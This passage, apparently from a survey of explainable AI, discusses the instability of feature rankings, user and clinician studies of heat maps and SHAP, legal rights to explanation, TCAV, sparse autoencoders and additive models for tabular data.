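Direct testing finds only the dependence that someone thought to test. A heat map can help by suggesting where to look. Such suggestions add little for a table of seven columns, because an analyst can test all seven.

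### Rankings and retrained models

In *The Attribution Impossibility* (May 2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads proved a second theorem, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once if retraining the model can reverse the order of two features. They link this condition to correlated columns. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

A ranking is "complete" here if it orders every pair of features without ties, which is different from the completeness of scores that sum to the change in output. Caraker and colleagues point out this difference, but elsewhere they wrongly describe the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which is why that theorem applies to them.

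Suppose one trained model relies more on income than on savings, and an equally good model relies more on savings. If both models must share one ranking without ties, it has to put one of the two columns first, so it is wrong about one of the models. Caraker and colleagues concede that this step of the proof is trivial. The more interesting question is how often retraining reverses the order.

They show that the order reverses half the time under ideal symmetry, where two columns play the same role in the data and the training procedure treats them alike. When one column is more important on average, the share of models that rank the pair the other way is about

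$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the average difference in importance, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference across retrained models, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difference equals the standard deviation, 16 per cent of models reverse the order. If it is twice as large, only 2 per cent do.

Correlation affects this formula only through $\sigma$, which it makes larger. In a linear model, the variance of the difference between two weights is proportional to $1/(1-\rho)$, so a correlation of 0.98 makes it 50 times as large as it would be with no correlation. Even without correlation, two columns of exactly equal importance would swap places in half of the models.

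The experiments show that correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on a table of breast tumour measurements. The largest perimeter and the largest area had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order reversed in 48 per cent of cases. Average area and the average number of concave points had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and reversed in only 2 per cent. In a table of real loans, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, yet their order was stable. The claim in the paper's subtitle, that no ranking can have all three properties "under collinearity", is therefore too broad.

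Some of the other figures are less reliable than the theorem. For two columns with a correlation of 0.9 and effects that differ by 0.2, the reversal rate is 48 per cent in one of the paper's tables and 0 in another. The tumour experiment changed the test data along with the model. When Caraker and colleagues kept the test data fixed, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37 to 23 per cent.

### Who needs one ranking for every model?

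The theorem counts a ranking as stable only if it stays the same for every retrained model, including models that use the columns differently. But a faithful explanation should change when the model changes. An applicant who wants to know why the bank's model rejected her doesn't need an explanation that also fits models the bank never used.

The conflict matters more to a researcher who wants to name the most important risk factor for a disease, or to an auditor who returns after the bank has retrained its model. It also shows how arbitrary an applicant's explanation can be. Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models in a simulation with 10,000 loan applications and five correlated kinds of income. For 43 per cent of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for the rejection depended on the model.

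The theorem also assumes that retraining produces a different model. XGBoost with no random sampling of rows or columns gave the same ranking all 50 times. Turning off sampling removes the visible instability but not its cause, because new data can still change which of two similar columns ranks higher.

Caraker and colleagues propose averaging each feature's importance over at least 25 models and reporting a tie where the order remains unclear. For the two tumour measurements, averaging reduced the reversal rate from 45 per cent with one model to 30 per cent with 25. They report a rate of zero with 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so every average of 50 was probably identical. The averaged importance also describes a training procedure, not the model that made a decision about a patient or an applicant.

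### Neighbouring pixels

The core argument of the ranking theorem applies to any two pixels whose order changes with retraining. But the proof that such reversals are inevitable assumes that swapping two features gives another model of the same kind. This holds for decision trees and for networks that connect every input to every unit. Convolutional networks slide the same filter across the picture, so they generally can't compute the version with two pixels swapped. The proof therefore doesn't generally cover them, even though neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually highly correlated.

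The theorem also concerns rankings of features by their average importance over many inputs, and that average means little for a fixed pixel in ordinary photographs. A tie between neighbouring pixels is nearly harmless, because nobody needs to know which of two dots on a dog's ear mattered more, but a tie between income and debt may leave a loan officer unable to give the main reason for a rejection. The problem becomes serious for images when the features are larger than pixels. One network may recognise a dog mainly by its ears and a retrained one mainly by its muzzle, and then no single ranking of these parts would be faithful to both.

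Caraker and colleagues tested one set of images, 64-pixel pictures of the digits 0 and 1. The table compares it with some of their other data sets. A pair counts as unstable if its order reversed in more than 10 per cent of cases.

| Data | Features | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 8 columns | 1 of 28 (4%) |
| Wine | 13 columns | 24 of 78 (31%) |
| Adult Income | 14 columns | 10 of 91 (11%) |
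| Breast tumours | 30 columns | 168 of 435 (39%) |
| Digits | 64 pixels | 572 of 2,016 (28%) |
| Communities and crime | 126 columns | 2,975 of 7,875 (38%) |

The pixels were at least as stable as the columns of several tables. This is weak evidence about image models in general, since the pictures were tiny and the models were boosted trees, not convolutional networks. A separate survey of 77 data sets found at least one unstable pair of features in 35 per cent of those with fewer than 20 features and in 93 per cent of those with 20 to 99. However, data sets with more features have more pairs that could be unstable, so the increase doesn't show that individual comparisons become less reliable.

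Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem needs only one column, and the ranking theorem needs only two. Both therefore apply to a bank's seven-column table, so neither explains why heat maps would be harder to trust than bar charts. The bank can work around these limits more easily, though, because its columns already show which changes are worth testing.

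## Whether people can use the explanations

A column name suggests which change to test, but that helps only if someone reads the explanation and acts on it. The reader may want to predict the model's output, catch its errors, discover a spurious feature or contest a decision, and an explanation that helps with one of these tasks can hinder another.

### What a reader can check

Suppose a clerk leaves a zero off the loan applicant's income, so the bank records it as $4,000 instead of $40,000. Her score drops from 0.90 to 0.18, and SHAP gives income a value of −1.02, by far the longest bar. She can't tell whether the bar is faithful to the model, but if the bank prints the recorded income next to it, she will notice the mistake because she knows what she earns. She can then ask what her score would be with the right figure.

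A patient can't check a heat map of her chest X-ray, because she doesn't know what any pixel should look like. Her radiologist can at least check where the highlight falls. A highlight on the letter P in the corner is a reason to question the classifier. If the highlight falls on the lung, the radiologist can check little else, because the map doesn't show whether the classifier responded to a shadow, a rib or the texture of the tissue.

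This suggests that people should benefit more from explanations of tabular models. Most of the large experiments testing what people can do with explanations date from 2018 to 2022, and their results are less clear.

### Apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and number of bathrooms, and the same predictions. The model used either two of these facts or all eight, and participants saw either the weight of each fact or no weights. Because the model was a weighted sum, the weights were a complete and faithful explanation of its predictions.

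The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. After ten practice apartments, the others were shown 12 more. For each one, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two weights of the simpler model were best at guessing its predictions, and people who saw eight weights were worst. But those who saw two weights followed the model no more closely than those who saw the eight-fact model without its weights, even though following the model would have made their estimates more accurate.

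The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added 350,000 dollars per bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who saw the model's weights could work out that the bathrooms alone added 1.05 million dollars, yet they corrected the prediction less than people who didn't see the weights.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues got the same result with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels. Their other two experiments suggest that the weights had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. When participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, those who saw the weights corrected its errors better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared.

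Named columns and a faithful explanation are therefore not enough to help people catch a model's errors. The participants were online workers, not estate agents, and they saw weights rather than SHAP or LIME scores. But a bar chart of those scores also gives people numbers to study, so it could distract them in the same way.

### Catching an image classifier's errors

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen asked 320 laypeople whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence in it. Some participants also saw a heat map from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that strongly supports the label. Others saw a heat map from a separate program that finds the main object in a picture without using the network. Another group saw the three most similar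 training photographs with the predicted label. The table shows how often each group was right.

| Shown in addition to label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Object finder that ignores the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

None of the heat maps made much difference to how well people judged the network's labels on ImageNet. On the dog breeds, Extremal Perturbation and the similar photographs made people significantly worse at this. The network mislabelled about two thirds of the photographs, half of which the researchers had altered to fool it. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have scored about 67 per cent, better than any group that judged dogs.

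Heat maps did better when Nguyen and colleagues estimated accuracy for unaltered photographs in their usual mix of easy and hard cases. On ImageNet, the network alone, using a confidence cut-off, reached 80.8 per cent. People who saw only the label and the confidence reached 84.8 per cent, and those who also saw a heat map reached up to 88.8 per cent. But all three kinds of heat map beat the network alone by 6 to 8 points, including the one that does not depend on the network. The maps may have helped by directing people's attention to the object rather than by explaining the prediction.

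*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four explanation methods, including Grad-CAM, on 950 people, in 19 studies of 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed it. In another, they saw four heat maps for the same photograph, each for a different possible label. They chose the map they thought belonged to the correct label, and the one they thought belonged to the network's prediction. The researchers hid the names of the labels so that participants had to rely on the maps.

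| Task | Birds, network right | Birds, network wrong | ImageNet, network right | ImageNet, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the prediction | 72% | 67% | 71% | 55% |
| Found the correct label (chance: 25%) | 71% | 26% | 51% | 30% |
| Found the network's prediction (chance: 25%) | 69% | 54% | 48% | 36% |

When the network misidentified a bird, participants picked out its prediction about half the time, but they did no better than chance at finding the correct species. The map for the predicted species evidently looked more convincing than the others, whether or not the prediction was right.

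A network can use the right part of the bird and still reach a wrong answer, so this doesn't show that Grad-CAM was unfaithful. Likewise, the weights for the apartment with three bathrooms correctly showed how the model arrived at a bad price. To catch an error, the reader needs to know something about birds or apartments that the model doesn't capture.

### Finding a spurious feature without a hint

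Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied whether explanations reveal a fault that the user doesn't already suspect. They trained some networks to rely on a spurious feature, such as a hospital tag on X-rays of hands, and others not to. They used SSIM, the measure of visual similarity from the randomisation tests, to compare each heat map with an ideal map that highlighted only the spurious feature.

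For networks that estimated the age of a child's bones, the similarity of the gradient map to the ideal map was 0.65 if the network relied on the tag and 0.56 if it didn't. For networks that identified dog breeds, the figures were 0.71 and 0.76, so the map highlighted the tag slightly more when the network didn't rely on it. This agrees with the watermark experiment. When the spurious feature was a blurred background, none of the heat maps showed it clearly.

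They also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the people had trained a machine learning model before, and only some knew that the classifier might rely on a spurious feature. The table shows the median answers.

| Shown to participants | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
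|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Predictions and SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Without a warning, SmoothGrad made people somewhat more doubtful about the faulty model, but their median answer was 3, the middle of the scale rather than a rejection. Median answers among people who saw SmoothGrad were the same with and without a warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heat maps can confirm a visible spurious feature if the user already suspects it and generates heat maps for pictures that contain it.

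*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the broader conclusion, arguing that some post hoc explanations may be effective even when the spurious feature is unknown. It proposes a way to measure how well an explanation method exposes such a feature. But an explanation may contain evidence of the feature that a person doesn't notice.

Tables probably have an advantage in this task, though Adebayo and colleagues tested only images. If a hospital's table had a column called "portable machine", a long bar next to that name would look suspicious even to someone who hadn't been warned about it. The advantage would shrink if the table had thousands of columns, or if the spurious information were spread over several harmless-looking columns.

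### Trials with clinicians

Recent studies have shifted from recruiting online workers to recruiting doctors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which a total of 861 clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of these studies, 37 included heat maps or other attribution methods. The table covers the studies that measured each outcome directly.

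| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Perceived clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The 23 positive results for diagnosis overstate the value of explanations, because some of the improvement came from the AI's predictions. In one study from this group, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5 per cent accurate alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and 31 per cent of the decisions that clinicians changed because of the explanation got worse.

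Many of the studies were also small. The median number of clinicians was 10. Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 45 emergency physicians saw Grad-CAM maps with an AI's predictions for chest X-rays during routine work, and they didn't change their diagnoses. But another study in real clinical settings, across three centres, reported a significant improvement in diagnosis.

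Explanations seem to offer little protection when the AI is wrong. In an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heat maps did not reduce reliance on incorrect suggestions. The review discusses this experiment separately because people had designed the explanations by hand. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88 per cent said it was important that an AI explain its diagnosis. Half of the participants trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations.

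Clinicians may also overestimate how well they understand an explanation. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often did this. High ratings for trust and usefulness are therefore weak evidence that an explanation helps.

### Studies that found gains

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues found that explanations improved dermatologists' diagnoses on average. Seventy-six dermatologists each judged 16 pictures of moles and melanomas with an AI's prediction, then judged the same pictures again with the prediction and an explanation. Their average accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent, or slightly less than one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

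Unlike heat maps, these explanations named a characteristic that dermatologists use to recognise melanoma, as well as marking a region. Doctors always saw the explanations on their second look at each picture, so part of the gain may have come from looking twice. Chanda and colleagues consider this unlikely because doctors remember medical images poorly, but a second look can help even someone who has forgotten the first.

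Other gains depend on how often the AI was right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations improved accuracy, but it tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In such a test, anything that makes people trust the AI more also makes them more accurate. This can also happen when the AI is sometimes wrong. Suppose a doctor is right in 80 per cent of cases and the AI in 90 per cent. If a heat map leads her to accept every prediction, her accuracy rises by ten percentage points, but she no longer catches any of the AI's errors.

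In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) used an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 sets of bone X-rays. In 2021, 40 radiographers and 54 students looked for abnormalities, first alone, then with a Grad-CAM map and finally with the AI's diagnosis. The feedback generally improved their accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong, and it didn't help students with X-rays that showed an abnormality. Their trust in the AI fell during the study, so trust doesn't always rise with accuracy.

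It is also unclear whether the benefit depends on a clinician's experience. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes work by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and did not significantly help experts. Chanda and colleagues, however, found no relationship between experience and improvement.

The evidence indicates that some explanations help people a little, especially those that add medical information, but not that heat maps help in general. To show that an explanation does more than persuade people, a study has to include some of the model's wrong predictions and report the results for them separately.

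### Heat maps against doctors' outlines

Testing explanations on doctors is slow, so researchers often compare heat maps with experts' outlines of the diseased area. *Fusion-Based Brain Tumor Classification Using Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (2025) measures the overlap between Grad-CAM++ maps and tumour outlines, and treats it as a direct measure of how well the model's "internal focus" matches the medically important region. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) uses overlap as one measure of fidelity, but says that only studies with medical professionals can assess usefulness.

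A high overlap shows that the map is plausible, since it highlights what a doctor would highlight. A low overlap can mean that the map is unfaithful or that the model is relying on the wrong part of the picture. *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* gives evidence for the second possibility. It examined pictures of polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and found that four AI algorithms were more accurate when the heat map covered more of the polyp. The maps probably missed the polyp partly because the algorithms were relying on other parts of the picture.

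Suppose a classifier relies on the polyp in 80 of 100 pictures and on a reflection from the camera's light in the other 20. A perfectly faithful explanation method would highlight the polyp in only 80 pictures. A program that finds polyps and ignores the classifier could highlight it in all 100 and would score higher in the comparison.

Overlap is also a weak predictor of how much a map helps people. Nguyen and colleagues compared three overlap measures with the accuracy of people who used the maps. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet. All the correlations for the dog breeds and for Extremal Perturbation were between −0.12 and 0.07. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between overlap and people's confidence in a prediction.

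Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which ten radiologists rated attribution maps for prostate scans. The radiologists gave the maps low ratings for trust, clarity and usefulness, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places. The ratings don't show whether the fault lay with the maps or the model.

### Comparing tables with images

None of these experiments gave people the same task with both a table and an image. The apartment and bird experiments differ in the task, the explanation and the knowledge people bring to it, so the difference between their results doesn't measure the effect of the data type. Nguyen and colleagues list earlier studies in which attributions helped people judge texts and predict low blood oxygen from medical tables. They also cite a study of house prices in which attributions helped little and sometimes did harm. Kim and colleagues argue that the user studies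 common for tabular models do not scale to the complexity of modern vision models.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* includes a test of tabular explanations that would also work for images. Its model suggests insulin doses and lists how much each feature contributed. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the features and their contributions without telling the clinicians that the explanations were false. If clinicians decide equally well with true and false explanations, they aren't using the content. Researchers could run the same test on X-rays by swapping two patients' heat maps, then compare how much false explanations harm decisions with images and with tabular data.

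### Reasons that the law requires

People may have a legal right to an explanation of a decision that affects their lives. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. Lenders usually list up to four reasons, such as card balances that are too high compared with the credit limits. This works well for tabular models, because the lender can name the columns that lowered the score most.

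The choice of baseline can still change the reasons. The official interpretation of Regulation B allows a lender to compare the applicant either with all applicants or with those who just passed. Suppose the bank's cut-off is 1.00, so it refuses the applicant from the worked example, who scores 0.90. On average, applicants who just pass earn 45,000 dollars, owe 20,000 dollars and have been in their jobs for 9 years.

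| Compared with | Income | Debt | Years in job | Main reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −0.30 | +0.40 | +0.10 | Income too low |
| Applicants who just pass | −0.10 | +0.40 | −0.40 | Too little time in the job |

Both notices would describe the model correctly, but the applicant would come away with a different idea of why the bank refused her.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about an automated credit check, that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The court said a complex formula alone would not be enough, but explaining how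 different data would have changed the result could help. A bank can check how a different income would have changed the result by running its model one more time.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role certain high-risk systems played in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. These laws don't exempt decisions based on images, and they don't require a bar chart or a heat map. But a person who wants to contest a decision needs a reason in words. A table's column names supply most of those words, whereas someone has to interpret the heat map for an X-ray, and a reason such as "a shadow in the left lung" goes beyond what the map shows.

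## Explanations made of concepts, and models built to be explained

A heat map explains a prediction only once someone puts what it shows into words. An analyst can instead start with a named concept and ask whether stripes, rather than particular pixels, led a network to predict "zebra". That question makes sense even though a pixel has no fixed meaning from one photograph to the next. A more radical alternative is to replace the model with one whose calculation a person can read.

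### Testing a network for stripes

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. It works on a trained network and uses its activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. To test whether "striped" matters for "zebra", an analyst takes five steps:

1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. In one test, 30 photographs per concept were enough.
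2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the concept activation vector $v$.
4. For each zebra photograph $x$, calculate how fast the "zebra" output $h$ changes as the activations $a(x)$ move in that direction.
5. Count the share of zebra photographs for which the output rises.

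$$S(x) = \nabla h\big(a(x)\big) \cdot v, \qquad \text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{zebra photographs with } S(x) > 0}{\text{all zebra photographs}}$$

Suppose the layer has only two activations and the vector for "striped" is (1, 0). If the gradients for three zebra photographs are (0.4, −0.2), (0.1, 0.5) and (−0.3, 0.6), the sensitivities are 0.4, 0.1 and −0.3. The TCAV score is 2/3 because two of the three sensitivities are positive. It would be the same if the first sensitivity were 40, because TCAV ignores the size of the sensitivities.

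Any set of photographs, even a meaningless one, produces a vector. In most networks, the output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, so at that layer the gradient is the same for every photograph and the score can only be 0 or 1. A random direction would score 1 half the time. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the test, typically 500 times with new random photographs, and accept a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5.

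This check can't rule out that a score reflects something the concept photographs share by chance, because the repeated runs replace only the random photographs. It would be safer to compare the score with scores for "concepts" made of random photographs. A concept can also pass the check without mattering much, since 500 runs are enough to make an average of 0.56 statistically significant.

In two well-known ImageNet networks, TCAV found that red mattered for "fire engine" and stripes for "zebra", and that the concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron". In a network that graded diabetic eye disease, a sign of moderate disease had a fairly high TCAV score for the grade "mild", and the network did often mistake mild cases for moderate ones.

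Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV in a case where the right answer was approximately known. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, taxis and cucumbers with captions written into them. The captions were always right for one network and less reliable for the others. A network that stays accurate on pictures without captions must be relying on the rest of the picture. By this measure, the networks recognised taxis mainly from the rest of the picture, but some relied on the caption for cucumbers. The TCAV scores followed the same pattern.

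Fifty people then looked at heat maps of these networks, made with Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. They correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. TCAV had an advantage here because it summarised a whole class, whereas the participants judged from four photographs at a time. The simplest test was to run the networks on pictures without captions, which is how the known answer was obtained.

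### What the vector points to

A concept vector captures whatever distinguishes the example photographs from the random ones. If most of the striped objects were photographed outdoors, the vector also points towards grass and sky. Kim and colleagues saw a version of this when they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to the concept "CEO" and pinstripes ranked highest.

*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) describes earlier work on the same weakness. Nicolson and colleagues found that the vector for a concept changes from layer to layer, overlaps with the vectors of related concepts and can depend on where the concept appears in the picture. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that two sets of examples of the same concept can produce quite different vectors. A high score for "striped" therefore shows that the network is sensitive to some direction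 that separates these striped pictures from others. An analyst still has to check that the direction represents stripes.

Wenkmann and Garreau proved that the variance of the vector shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples, and confirmed this on images, text, a table and models that combine images with text. But in most of their experiments the TCAV score didn't become steadier as $N$ grew. An analyst may get a score of 0.7 in one run, which suggests that the concept supports the class, and 0.5 in the next, which suggests no effect.

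They attribute this to borderline inputs, whose sensitivity is close to zero. Suppose one zebra photograph has an average sensitivity of 0.01, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N}$ across vectors, where $N$ is the number of random photographs. Its sensitivity is positive in 54 per cent of runs with 100 random photographs, and in 57 per cent with 300, the most that Wenkmann and Garreau used. With 10,000, the figure is still only 84 per cent. All the zebra photographs in a run share one vector, so the sensitivities of many borderline ones can change sign together. If a fifth of the photographs are borderline, the score can move by up to 0.2. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random photographs among several runs and averaging the scores.

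The tabular test used the Adult Income dataset, with "male" and "female" as concepts taken from the column for sex. The score varied there too, so the instability is not specific to images. But a concept vector adds little when the concept is already a column, because an analyst can change the entry and run the model again.

### Letting software find the concepts

TCAV tests only the concepts that someone thinks of. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that looks for concepts without being told what to look for. It turns a list of activations $a$ into a much longer list $z$ that is nearly all zeros, then tries to rebuild the activations from it:

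$$a \approx D z, \qquad \text{with at most } K \text{ non-zero entries in } z$$

Training minimises the squared reconstruction error and leaves the original network unchanged. Each column of the dictionary $D$ is a direction in activation space, which researchers call a concept. The entries of $z$, called codes, give the strength of each concept in one part of the picture.

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) trained such autoencoders on several vision models, including DINOv2, a general-purpose vision transformer. DINOv2 describes each patch of a photograph with 768 numbers, and the paper's usual dictionary had 3,840 directions, five times as many. Training took 50 passes over the 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, with more than 250 million patches in each pass. In a larger dictionary of 16,000 concepts, one direction responded to the shadows of dogs, and another to barbers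 but not to their customers.

The directions come without names. Researchers usually name a concept by looking at the pictures in which it is strongest and deciding what they have in common. Software can also suggest names. It uses a model trained on images and captions to score how well words match each picture, then finds a word whose scores rise and fall with the strength of the concept. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, applied this to a basketball photograph that their network had classified as volleyball, and reported the best of three suggestions for each concept. Two of the concepts behind the mistake got the sensible names "balls" and "jerseys". But a concept that the paper describes as limbs was named "flexible", and one it describes as a person with a shirt was named "rugby".

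Like a heat map, a feature's name can therefore be plausible without being faithful to the model. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) points out that the usual measures of autoencoders don't show whether a feature corresponds to a meaningful concept. Testing this on images often requires pairs of pictures that differ in a single attribute, such as the same bird with and without a red wing patch.

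To test whether a concept affects the output, researchers set its entry in $z$ to zero, rebuild the activations and run the rest of the network. This is the deletion test with concepts instead of pixels, and it has a similar weakness, since the altered activations may be unlike those of any real photograph. An ordinary autoencoder also loses some information. Fel and colleagues' autoencoders reproduced at best about 90 per cent of the variation in DINOv2's activations, and the network may use some of the rest.

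Parchami-Araghi and colleagues avoid this gap by making the autoencoder part of the network, so that the later layers receive only the reconstruction. The output is then an exact sum of contributions from the concepts. When they deleted concepts in order of contribution, the output fell faster than when they ranked the concepts by gradients or other approximate measures. Part of the fall came from a few concepts that contribute to every decision, but their ranking still did best when they protected those concepts from deletion. Adding the autoencoder lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet by less than three percentage points.

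### Does retraining find the same concepts?

Fel and colleagues trained each autoencoder four times on the same data with different random seeds. They paired the directions from two runs to maximise the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives results for dictionaries of 2,000 concepts on DINOv2. TopK autoencoders keep only the $K$ strongest concepts, and convex matrix factorisation is an older technique.

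| Method | Variation reproduced | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Autoencoder with a penalty on non-zero codes | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| Convex matrix factorisation | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 |

As a first approximation, Fel and colleagues take a similarity of around 0.5 to mean that half the concepts reappear after retraining and new ones replace the rest. The average would be the same if every direction had turned by 57 degrees, so it doesn't show how many concepts an analyst would recognise. On either interpretation, a second run may not reproduce a finding such as "the network has a concept for dog shadows".

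The last row shows their own remedy, which keeps every direction close to a weighted average of real activations, using 32,000 cluster centres to represent the data. The gain in stability is large, but it may come partly from a shared starting point. In the published code outline, the dictionary starts as a list of cluster centres, so two runs that use the same clusters begin with identical concepts, whatever the random seed.

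Stable concepts could still be the wrong ones, so Fel and colleagues also tested whether autoencoders recover known objects. They made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and checked whether some concept was active exactly when a given object was present. On DINOv2, accuracy was 0.81 for the TopK autoencoder and 0.94 for the relaxed archetypal one. With 20 possible objects, each one is missing from 80 per cent of the collages, so a concept that is never active would score 0.80, almost the same as the TopK autoencoder.

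*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that even an identical dictionary doesn't guarantee identical explanations. For example, let "wheel" be the direction (1, 0), "yellow" (0, 1) and "school bus" (0.71, 0.71). An autoencoder that may use up to two concepts can rebuild the activations (1, 1) either as one unit each of "wheel" and "yellow" or as 1.41 units of "school bus". Both are exact, so one training run may settle on the first and another on the second. The paper also shows that the codes become nearly unique if the concepts that occur in the data are distinct enough, and its modified autoencoder was more stable than the standard TopK version.

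The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on research likely to help AI safety work immediately or within 18 months, partly because it increasingly needs tools to investigate and catch misbehaviour in current models.

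### Additive models for tables

For tables, there is often no need to search a finished model for concepts, because the columns can serve as the concepts of a readable model. An additive model gives each column its own curve and adds up the readings:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

The last term covers a few column pairs that matter in combination. In an explainable boosting machine (EBM), the best-known modern version, each curve is the sum of thousands of small decision trees. The software cycles through the columns many times, and at each column it adds a tree that uses only that column and corrects a little of the remaining error.

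If the loan model were an EBM without pairwise terms, the applicant's bar for savings would be the height of the savings curve at her own savings. That height minus the curve's average height is exactly the marginal SHAP value, with no sampling needed. The curve also shows more than the bar can. For example, it distinguishes the models $x$ and $3x - 2x^2$, which gave savings the same score.

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described an additive model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The model assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated these patients more intensively, but using the model to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger. The explanation faithfully described an unsafe model, and doctors could see the problem in the term for asthma and remove it.

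Models this readable seem to lose little accuracy. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven additive models with seven common machine learning models on 20 tables and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. On Adult Income, the EBM software's developers reported a 93 per cent chance that their model ranks a random high earner above a random low earner. XGBoost was within about a percentage point, and logistic regression reached 91 per cent. But in 2025, Hollmann and colleagues reported that TabPFN, a network pretrained on artificial tables, outperformed boosted trees such as XGBoost on tables of up to 10,000 rows, so an EBM that matches XGBoost may still be less accurate than the best black box.

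Additive models leave some difficulties with tables. Retraining can still shift weight between the curves of correlated columns, and the hospital table would need 2,185 curves, more than anyone can read.

### Concept bottlenecks

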